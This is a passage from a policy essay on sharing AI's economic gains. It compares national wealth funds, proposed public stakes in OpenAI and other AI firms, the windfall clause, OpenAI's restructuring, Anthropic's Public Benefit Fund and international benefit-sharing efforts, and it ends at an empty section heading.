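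Norway created its fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. The fund held roughly $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, but it pays no dividends to individuals. The government may spend about 3% of the fund a year on average, which is what it expects the fund to earn after inflation. That is around $60 billion, or more than $10,000 a person. The money helps pay for hospitals, schools and pensions. The government can spend more in a recession and is supposed to spend less in good years.

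Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests only abroad, so that oil money doesn't overheat the country's economy. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and may not hold more than 10% of any listed company. Its largest holdings include Nvidia and Microsoft. Norway therefore already gets part of the profits from AI, through shares it bought at the market price rather than through donations from AI companies.

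In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the rules under which the country's sovereign wealth fund sells shares in companies for ethical reasons, after the finance minister warned that the rules might force it to sell its stakes in some of the largest American technology companies. It becomes harder for a country to act against a few companies as its public services depend more on their shares.

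Supporters of an American AI fund often cite the oil funds of Alaska and Norway, but Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the oil industry. The objection is a good one, because the public already owned the oil when the companies arrived, and nobody can move an oilfield to another country. Both governments charged for something they owned, whereas the United States would have to buy its shares in AI companies, accept them as a gift or take them.

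### The American proposals of 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI published a 13-page paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund, robot taxes and a four-day week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The fund would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people, including those who own no investments. The paper also suggested raising taxes on corporate income and the largest capital gains.

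The web page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), which presents the paper, calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By 9 June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses, stopped taking new ones and begun choosing researchers for grants of up to $100,000. Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that some critics thought the paper was a cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI could reply that it had at least offered to pay higher taxes, though the proposal does not bind it to do so.

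Asianet Newsable's *Trump administration reportedly in talks for U.S. government stake in OpenAI*, citing CNBC, said that OpenAI had been talking to the administration about a stake for more than a year. In July the *Financial Times* reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* valued the stake at $42.6 billion, based on investors' $852 billion valuation of OpenAI in March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted every leading American AI developer to give the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress.

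One way to pass on the stake would be to put shares into Trump accounts, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). These are investment accounts for American children, set up under a 2025 law. Putting the shares there would turn the gift into something close to universal basic capital for the young.

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan goes much further. His bill would transfer half of AI companies' stock to the public through a one-time tax on the largest companies, as PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) explains. The money would go to dividends, housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sanders expects the fund to hold $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion. The bill must therefore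 cover far more than OpenAI and Anthropic, which investors valued at about $1.8 trillion together this spring.

| Proposal | Value of the shares | Yearly payment per American | Yearly payment per person if shared worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $5 | $0.21 |
| 5% of OpenAI and of Anthropic | $91 billion | $11 | $0.45 |
| Sanders's 50% of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | $824 | $35 |

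These payments assume that the fund pays out 4% of its value each year to 340 million Americans or to eight billion people. OpenAI's stake would pay each American about $5 a year, and only $50 even if the company's value rose tenfold. Sanders's fund would pay almost as much per person as Alaska did in 2025 if it spent its entire annual payout on dividends and nothing on housing.

None of this is law. In August a congressional report warned that Sanders's bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Opponents could argue, for example, that it takes private property without compensation. President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026), and his administration had already acquired shares in the chipmaker Intel. *Ahead of massive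 IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported in late October that the companies still hadn't resolved key questions, including who would decide who benefits. It also covers a charitable fund that Anthropic announced that month, which is a company promise rather than a public fund.

### Capital flight and weaker investment

A company that faces a high tax in one country can report its profits in another or build its next data centre there. Growiec and colleagues expect tax havens and elaborate accounting schemes to make capital taxes ineffective unless governments cooperate. They think basic capital might be less vulnerable to this, since a government that owns shares has less need for high taxes. They also describe a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales inside the country. A company that moved its headquarters from California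 to Dubai would still owe the same amount on its American sales.

The United States probably has more freedom than most countries to take a large share of AI earnings for now, because so many of the researchers, chips and investors are there. If a small country tried to take half of a data centre's earnings, the company probably wouldn't build it there.

Taxes can also discourage investment even when no company leaves. Suppose investors will fund a data centre only if it earns at least 8%. They would build one that they expect to earn 12%, but not if a 50% tax on the return leaves them with 6%. A tax that lets companies deduct the whole investment at once avoids this problem. If a $100 data centre brings in $112, the government bears $50 of the cost and takes $56 of the revenue. The company makes $6 on its $50, which is still a 12% return.

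Norway taxes oil profits at 78% but lets companies deduct most of their investment immediately, and they have kept drilling. An AI company with a choice of countries would still prefer a lower rate, because it would earn the same percentage return on a larger share of the investment, such as 12% on $100 rather than on $50.

Sanders's tax would fall on shares that already exist, so in theory it would not affect new projects, provided investors believe it will happen only once. But a government that has taken half of a company's shares could do it again, and investors who expect this will treat the tax as a tax on future returns as well. OpenAI's offer avoids this problem because it is voluntary, but it is also so small for that reason.

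### Political capture

The concern raised in Schneier on Security that public ownership would weaken regulation also applies to OpenAI's smaller offer. Axios noted that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in whether it restricts the company's models. This was a practical issue in July, because Washington had delayed the release of GPT-5.6 days before the offer became public. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have an incentive never to let the companies fail. Taxpayers might then have to bail out a company whose shares were supposed to make them money.

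A profit tax already gives the government some of the same incentive, because the government takes a share of every profitable company's earnings. Owning 50% of a company would make that incentive much larger and more concentrated, and the government could also use its votes to direct the company.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that public stakes have "civic dividends" that critics overlook. Alaskans' loyalty to their fund supports this somewhat, although they were loyal to the payments they received from it, and that loyalty made it harder for the state to balance its budget.

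Norway's rules protect against a conflict of interest better than good intentions do, because a fund with small stakes in thousands of companies loses little when a regulator stops one of them from releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's paper also proposes diversified investments, but a fund that started with a gift of OpenAI shares would have the conflict of interest until it sold most of them. Once AI companies list on the stock market, as OpenAI plans to do in 2027, a government could buy a broad range of shares with tax revenue. It would have to pay the full price, and the public would gain only if the shares did better than other uses of the money.

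### People outside the country

None of these defences helps a farmer in Malawi, because an American fund would pay Americans. Her government could buy shares in AI companies, as Norway has, but Norway had oil money to invest, while Malawi would have to take the money from its clinics.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that poor countries should be able to tax digital transactions within their borders. This would raise very little in a country with few paying customers. If Malawi's roughly 22 million people spent an average of $1 a year on foreign AI services, a 10% tax would bring in $2.2 million, or ten cents per person. Korinek and Stiglitz also want a global minimum tax on capital, which would weaken the threat of capital flight but wouldn't by itself send the revenue to poor countries.

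Growiec and colleagues note that when foreigners own AI and the income from it goes abroad, inequality within a country may fall because nobody there receives that income. The country is still poorer, so figures for inequality within countries can improve while inequality between countries grows.

A national fund could spend part of its income abroad, and even a small part would make a large difference. If Sanders's fund paid out 4% a year and 1% of that payout went to other countries, they would receive $2.8 billion a year, almost as much as Guterres has requested in total for the UN's Global Fund on AI.

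## The record of company promises to share AI wealth

A company can send money to Malawi without a vote in Congress, so company promises appeal to people who want to share AI's gains across borders. AI developers have made several such promises, but most concern money that nobody has earned yet, and a promise commits a company to very little if the company can redefine it later.

### How a windfall clause would work

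*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the most detailed promise of this kind. An AI company would commit to donating part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that would be impossible without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. It would sign before any company had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The donations would be for the good of humanity, with particular attention to any harm the company's AI had caused.

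The donation works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive bracket of profit. The brackets are set as shares of world output, so inflation can't trigger the clause.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit, or $61 for each of eight billion people.

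World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company would start to pay once its yearly profit passed about $120 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, already earns about that much, but even with a profit of $150 billion it would owe only $300 million. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to make small payments near the threshold to test the system and show that they meant to honour it. The specialist AI developers are much further from the threshold. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate, its operating profit would be about $7.4 billion a year, a sixteenth of the threshold.

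In 2019 the promise looked cheap. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards, and put the expected cost at about $650 million in present value. That was only 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave away in cash in 2015. (A discount rate of exactly 10% gives a cost nearer $1 billion, but this hardly affects their argument.)

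Their legal argument also rests on the low expected cost. American directors must act in the best interests of their corporation, but courts give them a lot of freedom to decide what those are. Judges have upheld gifts to charity on the theory that generosity helps the company. Courts also judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. In 2005 Facebook, which had been worth $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that eventually earned him over $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been an absurd salary for a small company, but the options were reasonable at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues think a windfall clause would be legal for the same reason.

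This argument weakens as the windfall becomes more likely. Suppose a company now had a 10% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2041. At a discount rate of 10%, the promise's expected cost would be roughly $120 billion, and shareholders would have a much better reason to sue.

### Evasion, enforcement and competition

A company could avoid paying by moving profits to an affiliate that hadn't signed, or by choosing favourable accounting methods. It could also keep its profits low for years by spending heavily on growth. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A developer with commitments that large could become very valuable long before it owed anything under a clause based on profit.

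O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting and monitoring could prevent some evasion, but they concede that the clause probably can't solve the problem of a company deliberately breaking its word. Enforcement would depend on who could sue. A charity set up to receive the money would have a strong reason to sue and a contract to enforce, whereas a promise made only to humanity would give no specific person or organization a legal claim.

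Competition is a harder problem. O'Keefe and colleagues aim to keep companies that sign competitive with those that don't, but they don't show that their brackets achieve this. A company whose profits reached 3% of today's world output, or $3.6 trillion, would owe about $490 billion, and a rival that hadn't signed could spend that much on chips. The companies could agree that the clause takes effect only when all the leading developers have signed, but then any one of them could block it.

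Some critics would prefer to tax windfall profits and let elected governments spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, and suggest that the clause could reduce a company's donation if the combined burden of taxes and the donation became too high. The clause's advantage is that supporters only have to persuade individual companies, and the money can go abroad. Seger and colleagues note that signing would be a powerful way for a developer to show its commitment to the common good, but no leading developer appears to have signed.

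### OpenAI's Charter and the cap on returns

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still only a charity. In it, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. It also promised that if another careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. However, the Charter doesn't specify how much OpenAI would share, when, or with whom.

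The cap on profits was more precise. In March 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it created a company under the charity's control and sold stakes in it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected lower limits for later investors. Anything above the limits would belong to the charity. For example, if one of the first investors put in $10 million and the stake produced $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the charity would receive the other $4 billion.

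A hundredfold return is so large that the cap might never have mattered. OpenAI reportedly also agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would raise it from 100 times the original investment to about 620 times within ten years. But if AI had made the company rich enough for investors to reach their caps, the charity would have received every dollar above them, whereas a company would never give up more than half of the profits in any bracket under the windfall clause.

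### What OpenAI's charity gained and gave up

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for a more conventional company, which would raise money by selling ordinary shares and which the charity would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities, so the plan could go ahead only if neither objected.

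In April 2025, law professors, Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring plan and keep the charity in control of the company. A coalition of Californian nonprofits wanted OpenAI to hand the full value of its charitable assets to independent organisations. The letter's signatories mainly wanted to preserve the charity's power over a dangerous technology, while the coalition cared more about who would spend the money.

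In May OpenAI agreed to leave the charity in control, and the restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It received about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27% and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also got the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

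In exchange, the Foundation lost its claim to everything above the caps. Whether this was a good bargain depends on how much OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose the caps had limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total.

| Total that OpenAI's owners eventually receive | Charity's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
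| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The $1 trillion is an assumption, and the Foundation's right to extra shares would narrow the gap in the last row. But whatever the exact figure, the Foundation does better than before if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if it is wildly successful. With $10 trillion, the difference would be $800 for each person alive. The restructuring therefore gave up the part of the old arrangement that was designed for a windfall.

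The Foundation did gain something from the exchange. It traded a claim that might never have paid anything for shares that it can borrow against or sell to fund grants. It also no longer has to worry that OpenAI will keep raising the caps to attract investors.

The attorneys general allowed the restructuring on several conditions. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to how it is run. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had also secured commitments that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose and stay in the state. These conditions give outsiders some power over OpenAI, but they concern safety and control far more than distribution. They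 don't set how much the Foundation must give away each year.

Harvard's Jesse Fried doesn't think that turning OpenAI into a public benefit corporation solves its governance problem, according to Fortune (2026), which compares OpenAI to Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. After the board tried to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory, Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months. It later sold the local business to an owner who kept selling there, and eventually spun off its ice cream businesses.

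The OpenAI Foundation has much more power than the Ben & Jerry's board had, because it can dismiss the company's directors. But it may be reluctant to use that power. The two boards have most of their members in common, and nearly all the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI, so a decision that lowered the company's value would also leave the Foundation with less to give. Fortune reports that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, lost his court challenge to its conversion in May 2026.

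The Foundation's three initial programmes cover diseases, AI resilience and civil society. The civil society programme aims to help communities around the world use AI. In September 2026 the Foundation presented a project on AI that people can talk to, and added Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, to its board. Its mission is broad enough to cover all of this, but too broad to entitle anyone in a poor country to a particular sum. Its approved grants are still well under 1% of its assets.

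### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start and has never been controlled by a charity. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects.

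That duty doesn't give anyone a claim to the company's money. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. A farmer in Malawi could not sue, even though she might be the kind of person Anthropic means by "humanity".

Anthropic made a more specific promise on 18 October 2026, when it committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic said the fund might make large donations to established nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations.

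The rule for adding shares can be read in two ways, with very different results. Suppose the company becomes ten times as valuable as the baseline. If each step is a 50% rise from the previous step, the company will have passed five steps, and the fund could own 15% of it. If each step is a rise of 50% of the baseline, the company will have passed 18 steps, and the fund could own 41%. On either reading, the board can refuse every addition of shares.

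Still, a rising share is a good idea. Like the windfall clause, it gives the public a larger proportion when the company does extremely well. It also avoids the problem of low reported profits, since the shares can gain value while Anthropic spends everything it earns on data centres.

### A company-owned fund compared with a foundation

The fund will be a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Mark Zuckerberg also uses an LLC for his philanthropy. Anthropic chose this form so it can move between different kinds of giving. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report experts' views on what that means in practice.

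An LLC is exempt from the 5% payout rule for private foundations and discloses less than they do. It gets no tax deduction for setting shares aside, and Anthropic can claim one only when the shares go to a public charity. But an LLC can make payments to individuals that a charity could not. If Anthropic wanted to pay a monthly income to translators who had lost their work to AI, for instance, an LLC might make that easier.

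Willison (2026) points out that a public benefit corporation like Anthropic doesn't have to file the yearly public tax documents that revealed the changes in OpenAI's mission. Anthropic now has to publish detailed accounts for investors, but these don't have to list every grant or explain how the fund chose the people it helped.

Ownership matters even more than disclosure. A company that holds its own shares through a subsidiary hasn't yet given anything away, because its shareholders still own the subsidiary. The public gains only when the fund transfers the shares to someone else, or sells them and spends the money. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, similarly told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement expressed an intention to act later rather than "an act now".

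Other reactions were mixed. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment at a time when some billionaires are playing down philanthropy. He recommended that the fund support existing, effective nonprofits, and warned against the "arrogance" of technology founders who assume that business success makes them good at giving. Katherina Rosqueta of the University of Pennsylvania stressed the flexibility of an LLC. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure.

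Marcus's complaint about control fairly describes an LLC, but Anthropic could still address it. In October it promised to publish more about the fund's structure and governance in the following months. Anthropic could give the fund independent managers, a minimum payout and a duty to publish its grants without turning it into a charity.

Anthropic also says that about 20% of its shares will go towards the public good, Pollard and Grantham-Philips report. The fund's 5% is a quarter of that, and much of the rest is presumably shares that founders and employees intend to donate. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). Those gifts could be much larger than the fund, but each founder can choose the causes. Most causes a rich American might reasonably support would do little for the village without electricity.

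### After the stock market listing

Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November 2026, a month after the announcement. The public offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*). The shares opened at $111.50, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Zinner reports that they had fallen to $88.91 by the close the next day, which valued the company at about $1.6 trillion.

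In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had said that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public purpose. The strong demand suggests that a promise of 5% didn't deter many of them. They may have thought the fund was good for Anthropic's reputation, or would cost them very little.

The listing also settled who has power over the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits, so they could win an ordinary shareholder vote on the fund by themselves. But the board decides whether to add more shares to the fund, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, elects four of the seven directors. The trustees, who include former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, own no Anthropic shares and receive none of its profits. The four directors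 they elect would have enough votes to enlarge the fund if they wanted to.

Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, because together with employees they can overrule the Trust. The founders' generosity and the trustees' independence are therefore the main assurances that the fund will grow, and the people who might receive its money have no vote.

Anthropic's suppliers are in a much stronger position because they can sue if the company doesn't pay. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. The fund's 5% stake is worth a little more than that, but no contract sets a deadline for spending any of it.

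### What the shares would be worth to each person

At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 5% of the company was worth about $48 billion. Divided among eight billion people, that would have been a single payment of about $6 each, or about 24 cents a year if the fund kept the shares and paid out a 4% return. The listing has raised both amounts by about two-thirds.

| Holding | Value | One payment to each person alive | Yearly payment at 4% |
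|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of Anthropic, May 2026 | $48 billion | $6 | $0.24 |
| 5% of Anthropic at the offer price | $75 billion | $9 | $0.38 |
| 5% of Anthropic on 20 November 2026 | $80 billion | $10 | $0.40 |
| OpenAI Foundation's interests at the end of 2025 | $167 billion | $21 | $0.84 |
| 5% of Anthropic if it became ten times as valuable | $800 billion | $100 | $4 |

Even the yearly 40 cents depends on the share price. The fund's 5% share of Anthropic's recent operating profit of $7.4 billion a year would be $370 million, or less than five cents a person. Anthropic isn't expected to pay dividends soon, so the fund would have to sell shares, and it would shrink unless the remaining shares rose in value.

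The fund's $3.2 billion a year would be too little per person to call a dividend for everyone, but that is a poor reason to dismiss it. An equal payment to everyone would be a strange use of the money, which could instead provide a basic income in one poor country. GiveDirectly's long-term payments in Kenya come to about $270 a year per adult. Before delivery costs, $3.2 billion could pay that much to nearly 12 million adults, about as many as live in Malawi. Or it could cover, every year, the $3 billion that Guterres wants for the UN's Global Fund on AI.

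A universal payment would matter only if profits were enormous. Paying everyone in the world $100 a year would cost $800 billion. If the fund owned 5% of Anthropic and received its full share of the profits, the company would need an annual profit of $16 trillion to cover that, about 13% of today's world output. A windfall clause could raise the same amount from a company with a profit of about $5.1 trillion, because most of that profit would fall in the 20% bracket.

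Anthropic's growth rule could lower the figure if the board approved every increase. Suppose the baseline is $1.6 trillion and the company's value grows by 50% ten times in a row. It would be worth about $92 trillion, and the fund would own 25% of it. At a 4% return, Anthropic would earn $3.7 trillion and the fund could pay everyone about $115 each year. That profit is 500 times what Anthropic makes now. If AI never becomes that profitable, company promises can still fund clinics and cash payments in the poorest places, but they can't give everybody a meaningful income.

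### Comparing the commitments

| Commitment | Trigger | Size | Legal force | Beneficiaries | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause (O'Keefe and colleagues) | Profit above 0.1% of world output | 1% to 50% of the profit in each bracket | A contract, if a company signs one | Humanity broadly | Not settled |
| OpenAI's cap, 2019–2025 | Returns above each investor's limit | Everything above the limits | Strong until OpenAI replaced it | Humanity, through a charity | The charity's board |
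| OpenAI Foundation's stake | None, since it already owns the shares | About 26% of OpenAI, plus a right to more | Charity law and conditions set by two states | Humanity, including through safety work | The Foundation's board |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Stockholder approval, then growth in value | 5% of Anthropic, with optional steps of 2% | Weak, because Anthropic owns the fund | Open | Anthropic's board on extra shares, not yet specified for grants |
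| Anthropic founders' pledge | The founders' own timing | 80% of their wealth | A personal promise | Causes they choose | Each founder |

The OpenAI Foundation's stake is the strongest of these commitments today. It is the largest, the shares already belong to a charity, and two attorneys general can investigate if the charity misuses them. The old cap would have been worth more in a windfall and also had a legal basis, but OpenAI negotiated it away six years later, before the charity had received anything from it. A company could likewise negotiate away a windfall clause if whoever was due to receive the money agreed.

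Anthropic could make its fund harder to undo by transferring the 5% to an independent charity now. It would lose some flexibility, and the charity might have to sell shares before it could pay individuals or fund unusual projects. Anthropic could also announce the baseline and make the 2% steps automatic. These changes would cost shareholders more than the present promise does because they would settle terms that it leaves open.

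## The record of international efforts to share AI

A treaty or a global fund would not depend on the goodwill of one company's board. Governments can also tax profits and set up organisations in which poor countries have a vote. So far, though, they have produced many declarations about sharing AI, a few new bodies and very little money. The best-known plan, the UN's Global Fund for AI, doesn't seem to have received any public pledges.

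### Sharing the means to build AI

Compute is easy to share because a donor can ship chips or give people time on its data centres. Dennis and colleagues also suggest that countries could buy computing power together, the way European governments share the cost of the particle accelerators at CERN.

Pooling saves money because few users need their chips all the time. Suppose each of ten universities needs 100 chips on one day in ten. If each buys its own, together they own 1,000 chips and leave 900 idle on average. A shared pool of 200 would be enough on about 93% of days if the busy days fall at random.

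Shared compute first reaches researchers and software developers, and other people gain only if those developers build something useful. It also won't put a poor country at the frontier. OpenAI used an estimated $78 million of compute to train GPT-4, which is now an old model, and Google used $191 million for Gemini Ultra. Adapting an existing model to Chichewa costs far less. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, found that countries can benefit without building frontier models, and that AI for specific tasks in health and farming has already produced documented gains.

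AI expertise is harder to share than chips. Leading companies pay their top researchers more than $1 million a year, so engineers trained in Nairobi may move to San Francisco. Microsoft and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, planned an innovation lab in Nairobi as part of a $1 billion digital initiative for Kenya. Jobs at such labs might keep some engineers at home, though they would be working with foreign companies.

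Language data is cheap and fairly safe to share. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation and about 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, set a goal of helping more than three billion people use AI in their own language and voice within five years (Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026)). The foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says her water has broken, which a model might translate as "thrown away water". A nurse who relied on that translation could miss the start of labour.

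Google, one of the coalition's partners, was already paying for a project to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs a data-sharing platform owned by Mozilla, wants communities to contribute recordings on their own terms, because AI developers have often taken language data from the web without asking. Pollard (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that the coalition will have a secretariat to track what each partner promised, but that it was still working out its governance when it launched.

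Taking chips away from the leading developers could also delay advances that would help poor countries. This risk is small for now because the biggest companies spend more than the UN fund's target every two days.

### Sharing access to finished systems

A government or donor can pay for people to use a model, or a company can charge them less. In early 2025, sending a million tokens to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and getting a million back cost $18. Dennis and colleagues calculate that this was about 9% of a month's GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were already falling quickly, so each year cost alone becomes a weaker reason for a subsidy.

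Charging less in poor countries can raise a company's profit. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month in Norway and $2 in Malawi, and each user costs the company $1 a month to serve. If 1,000 Malawians subscribe who would never have paid $20, the company makes an extra $1,000 a month. But some Norwegians could disguise their location and pay the Malawian price. Each one who did would cost the company $18 a month, so 56 of them would wipe out the gain.

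Dennis and colleagues found no leading developer that varied its prices by country in January 2025. Later that year, OpenAI launched a cheaper, more limited plan in India. The limits give people in rich countries less reason to seek out the Indian plan, because they would still have to pay more for the full product.

Governments have spent little on giving other countries access to AI. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, which lends money to foreign buyers of American goods, approved nearly $8 million for purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. That is about $2 million a year for the whole world, in export financing rather than gifts.

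This route mostly reaches people who already have a phone and a connection, and suppliers can exclude whole countries. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus or North Korea. Sanctions and security may justify some of these exclusions, but more than a billion people live in those countries, and few of them chose their government's foreign policy.

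### Sharing money

Money is the most flexible and least dangerous thing to share. A rich country could tax AI profits and put the revenue into its aid budget, or several governments could set up a joint fund. Dennis and colleagues also describe an international public wealth fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. The fund would act as insurance for poor countries, much as universal basic capital would for individuals.

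Donors have a poor record of keeping this kind of promise. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, but no court can enforce the target, and only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded it in 2023.

A fund also has to choose how to divide the money. If it gave every country $30 million, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people would get $3,000 each and Nigeria's 230 million would get 13 cents each. Dividing the money by population would be fairer to individuals, but Tuvalu's share of the two countries' combined $60 million would then be about $2,600, too little to hire one computer scientist. Paying people directly would avoid corrupt officials, but a government could reasonably object to foreigners running a large welfare programme in its territory.

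### Keeping shared AI from being misused

Misuse is mainly a danger with chips, training methods and downloadable models, and much less so with language recordings, medicines or cash.

Suppose releasing a downloadable model would bring poor countries $10 billion in benefits but also make it easier to cause a pandemic that would cost the world $20 trillion. If the release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of that pandemic, the expected harm is $2 billion and the release looks worthwhile. At 1 in 1,000, the expected harm rises to $20 billion, which is more than the benefits. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so people who agree about the benefits can still disagree about the release.

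Suppliers can often avoid the choice by keeping the model on their own machines, where they can filter dangerous requests. Cloud companies could check whether a customer is using donated computing power to train a risky model. Engineers might eventually build such controls into the chips, though Dennis and colleagues caution that this needs much more research. But filters may be weaker in the places sharing is meant to help. The UN's panel found that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages for which developers have little data.

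*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of Oxford, defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its framework combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. By this definition, a company that released a dangerous model for free would not be sharing benefits, however many people used it.

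That is a sensible aim, but somebody still has to decide which models are dangerous. If only the few countries that build advanced AI decide, they could cite safety to withhold a model when their real concern is that it would help a commercial rival. Poor countries would have more reason to trust the decision if they helped make it.

### Development, independence and bargaining

Governments share AI for at least three reasons. Some want to reduce poverty. Some want poorer countries to be able to develop and regulate AI themselves, which Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination. Others want something in return, such as votes, customers or a promise to follow safety rules.

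These aims often conflict over whether the giver should be able to take the benefit back. A government that offers AI as part of a deal prefers a service it can switch off if the other country breaks the deal. A country that wants independence prefers chips on its own soil or a model that nobody can take away. Someone concerned only with poverty might not mind either way, as long as poor people keep getting the benefit.

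The conditions attached to a transfer can also undermine its purpose. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, rich countries helped pay for clean technology in poorer ones. Many projects came with restrictive terms on intellectual property, which made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology to local needs. An AI company could cause the same problem by donating computing power to a ministry on condition that the ministry use only the company's products.

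Bargaining may also produce nothing that poor people value. A government that wants allies may offer border-control AI to a country whose clinics have no electricity.

### Whether states would accept safety rules in exchange for benefits

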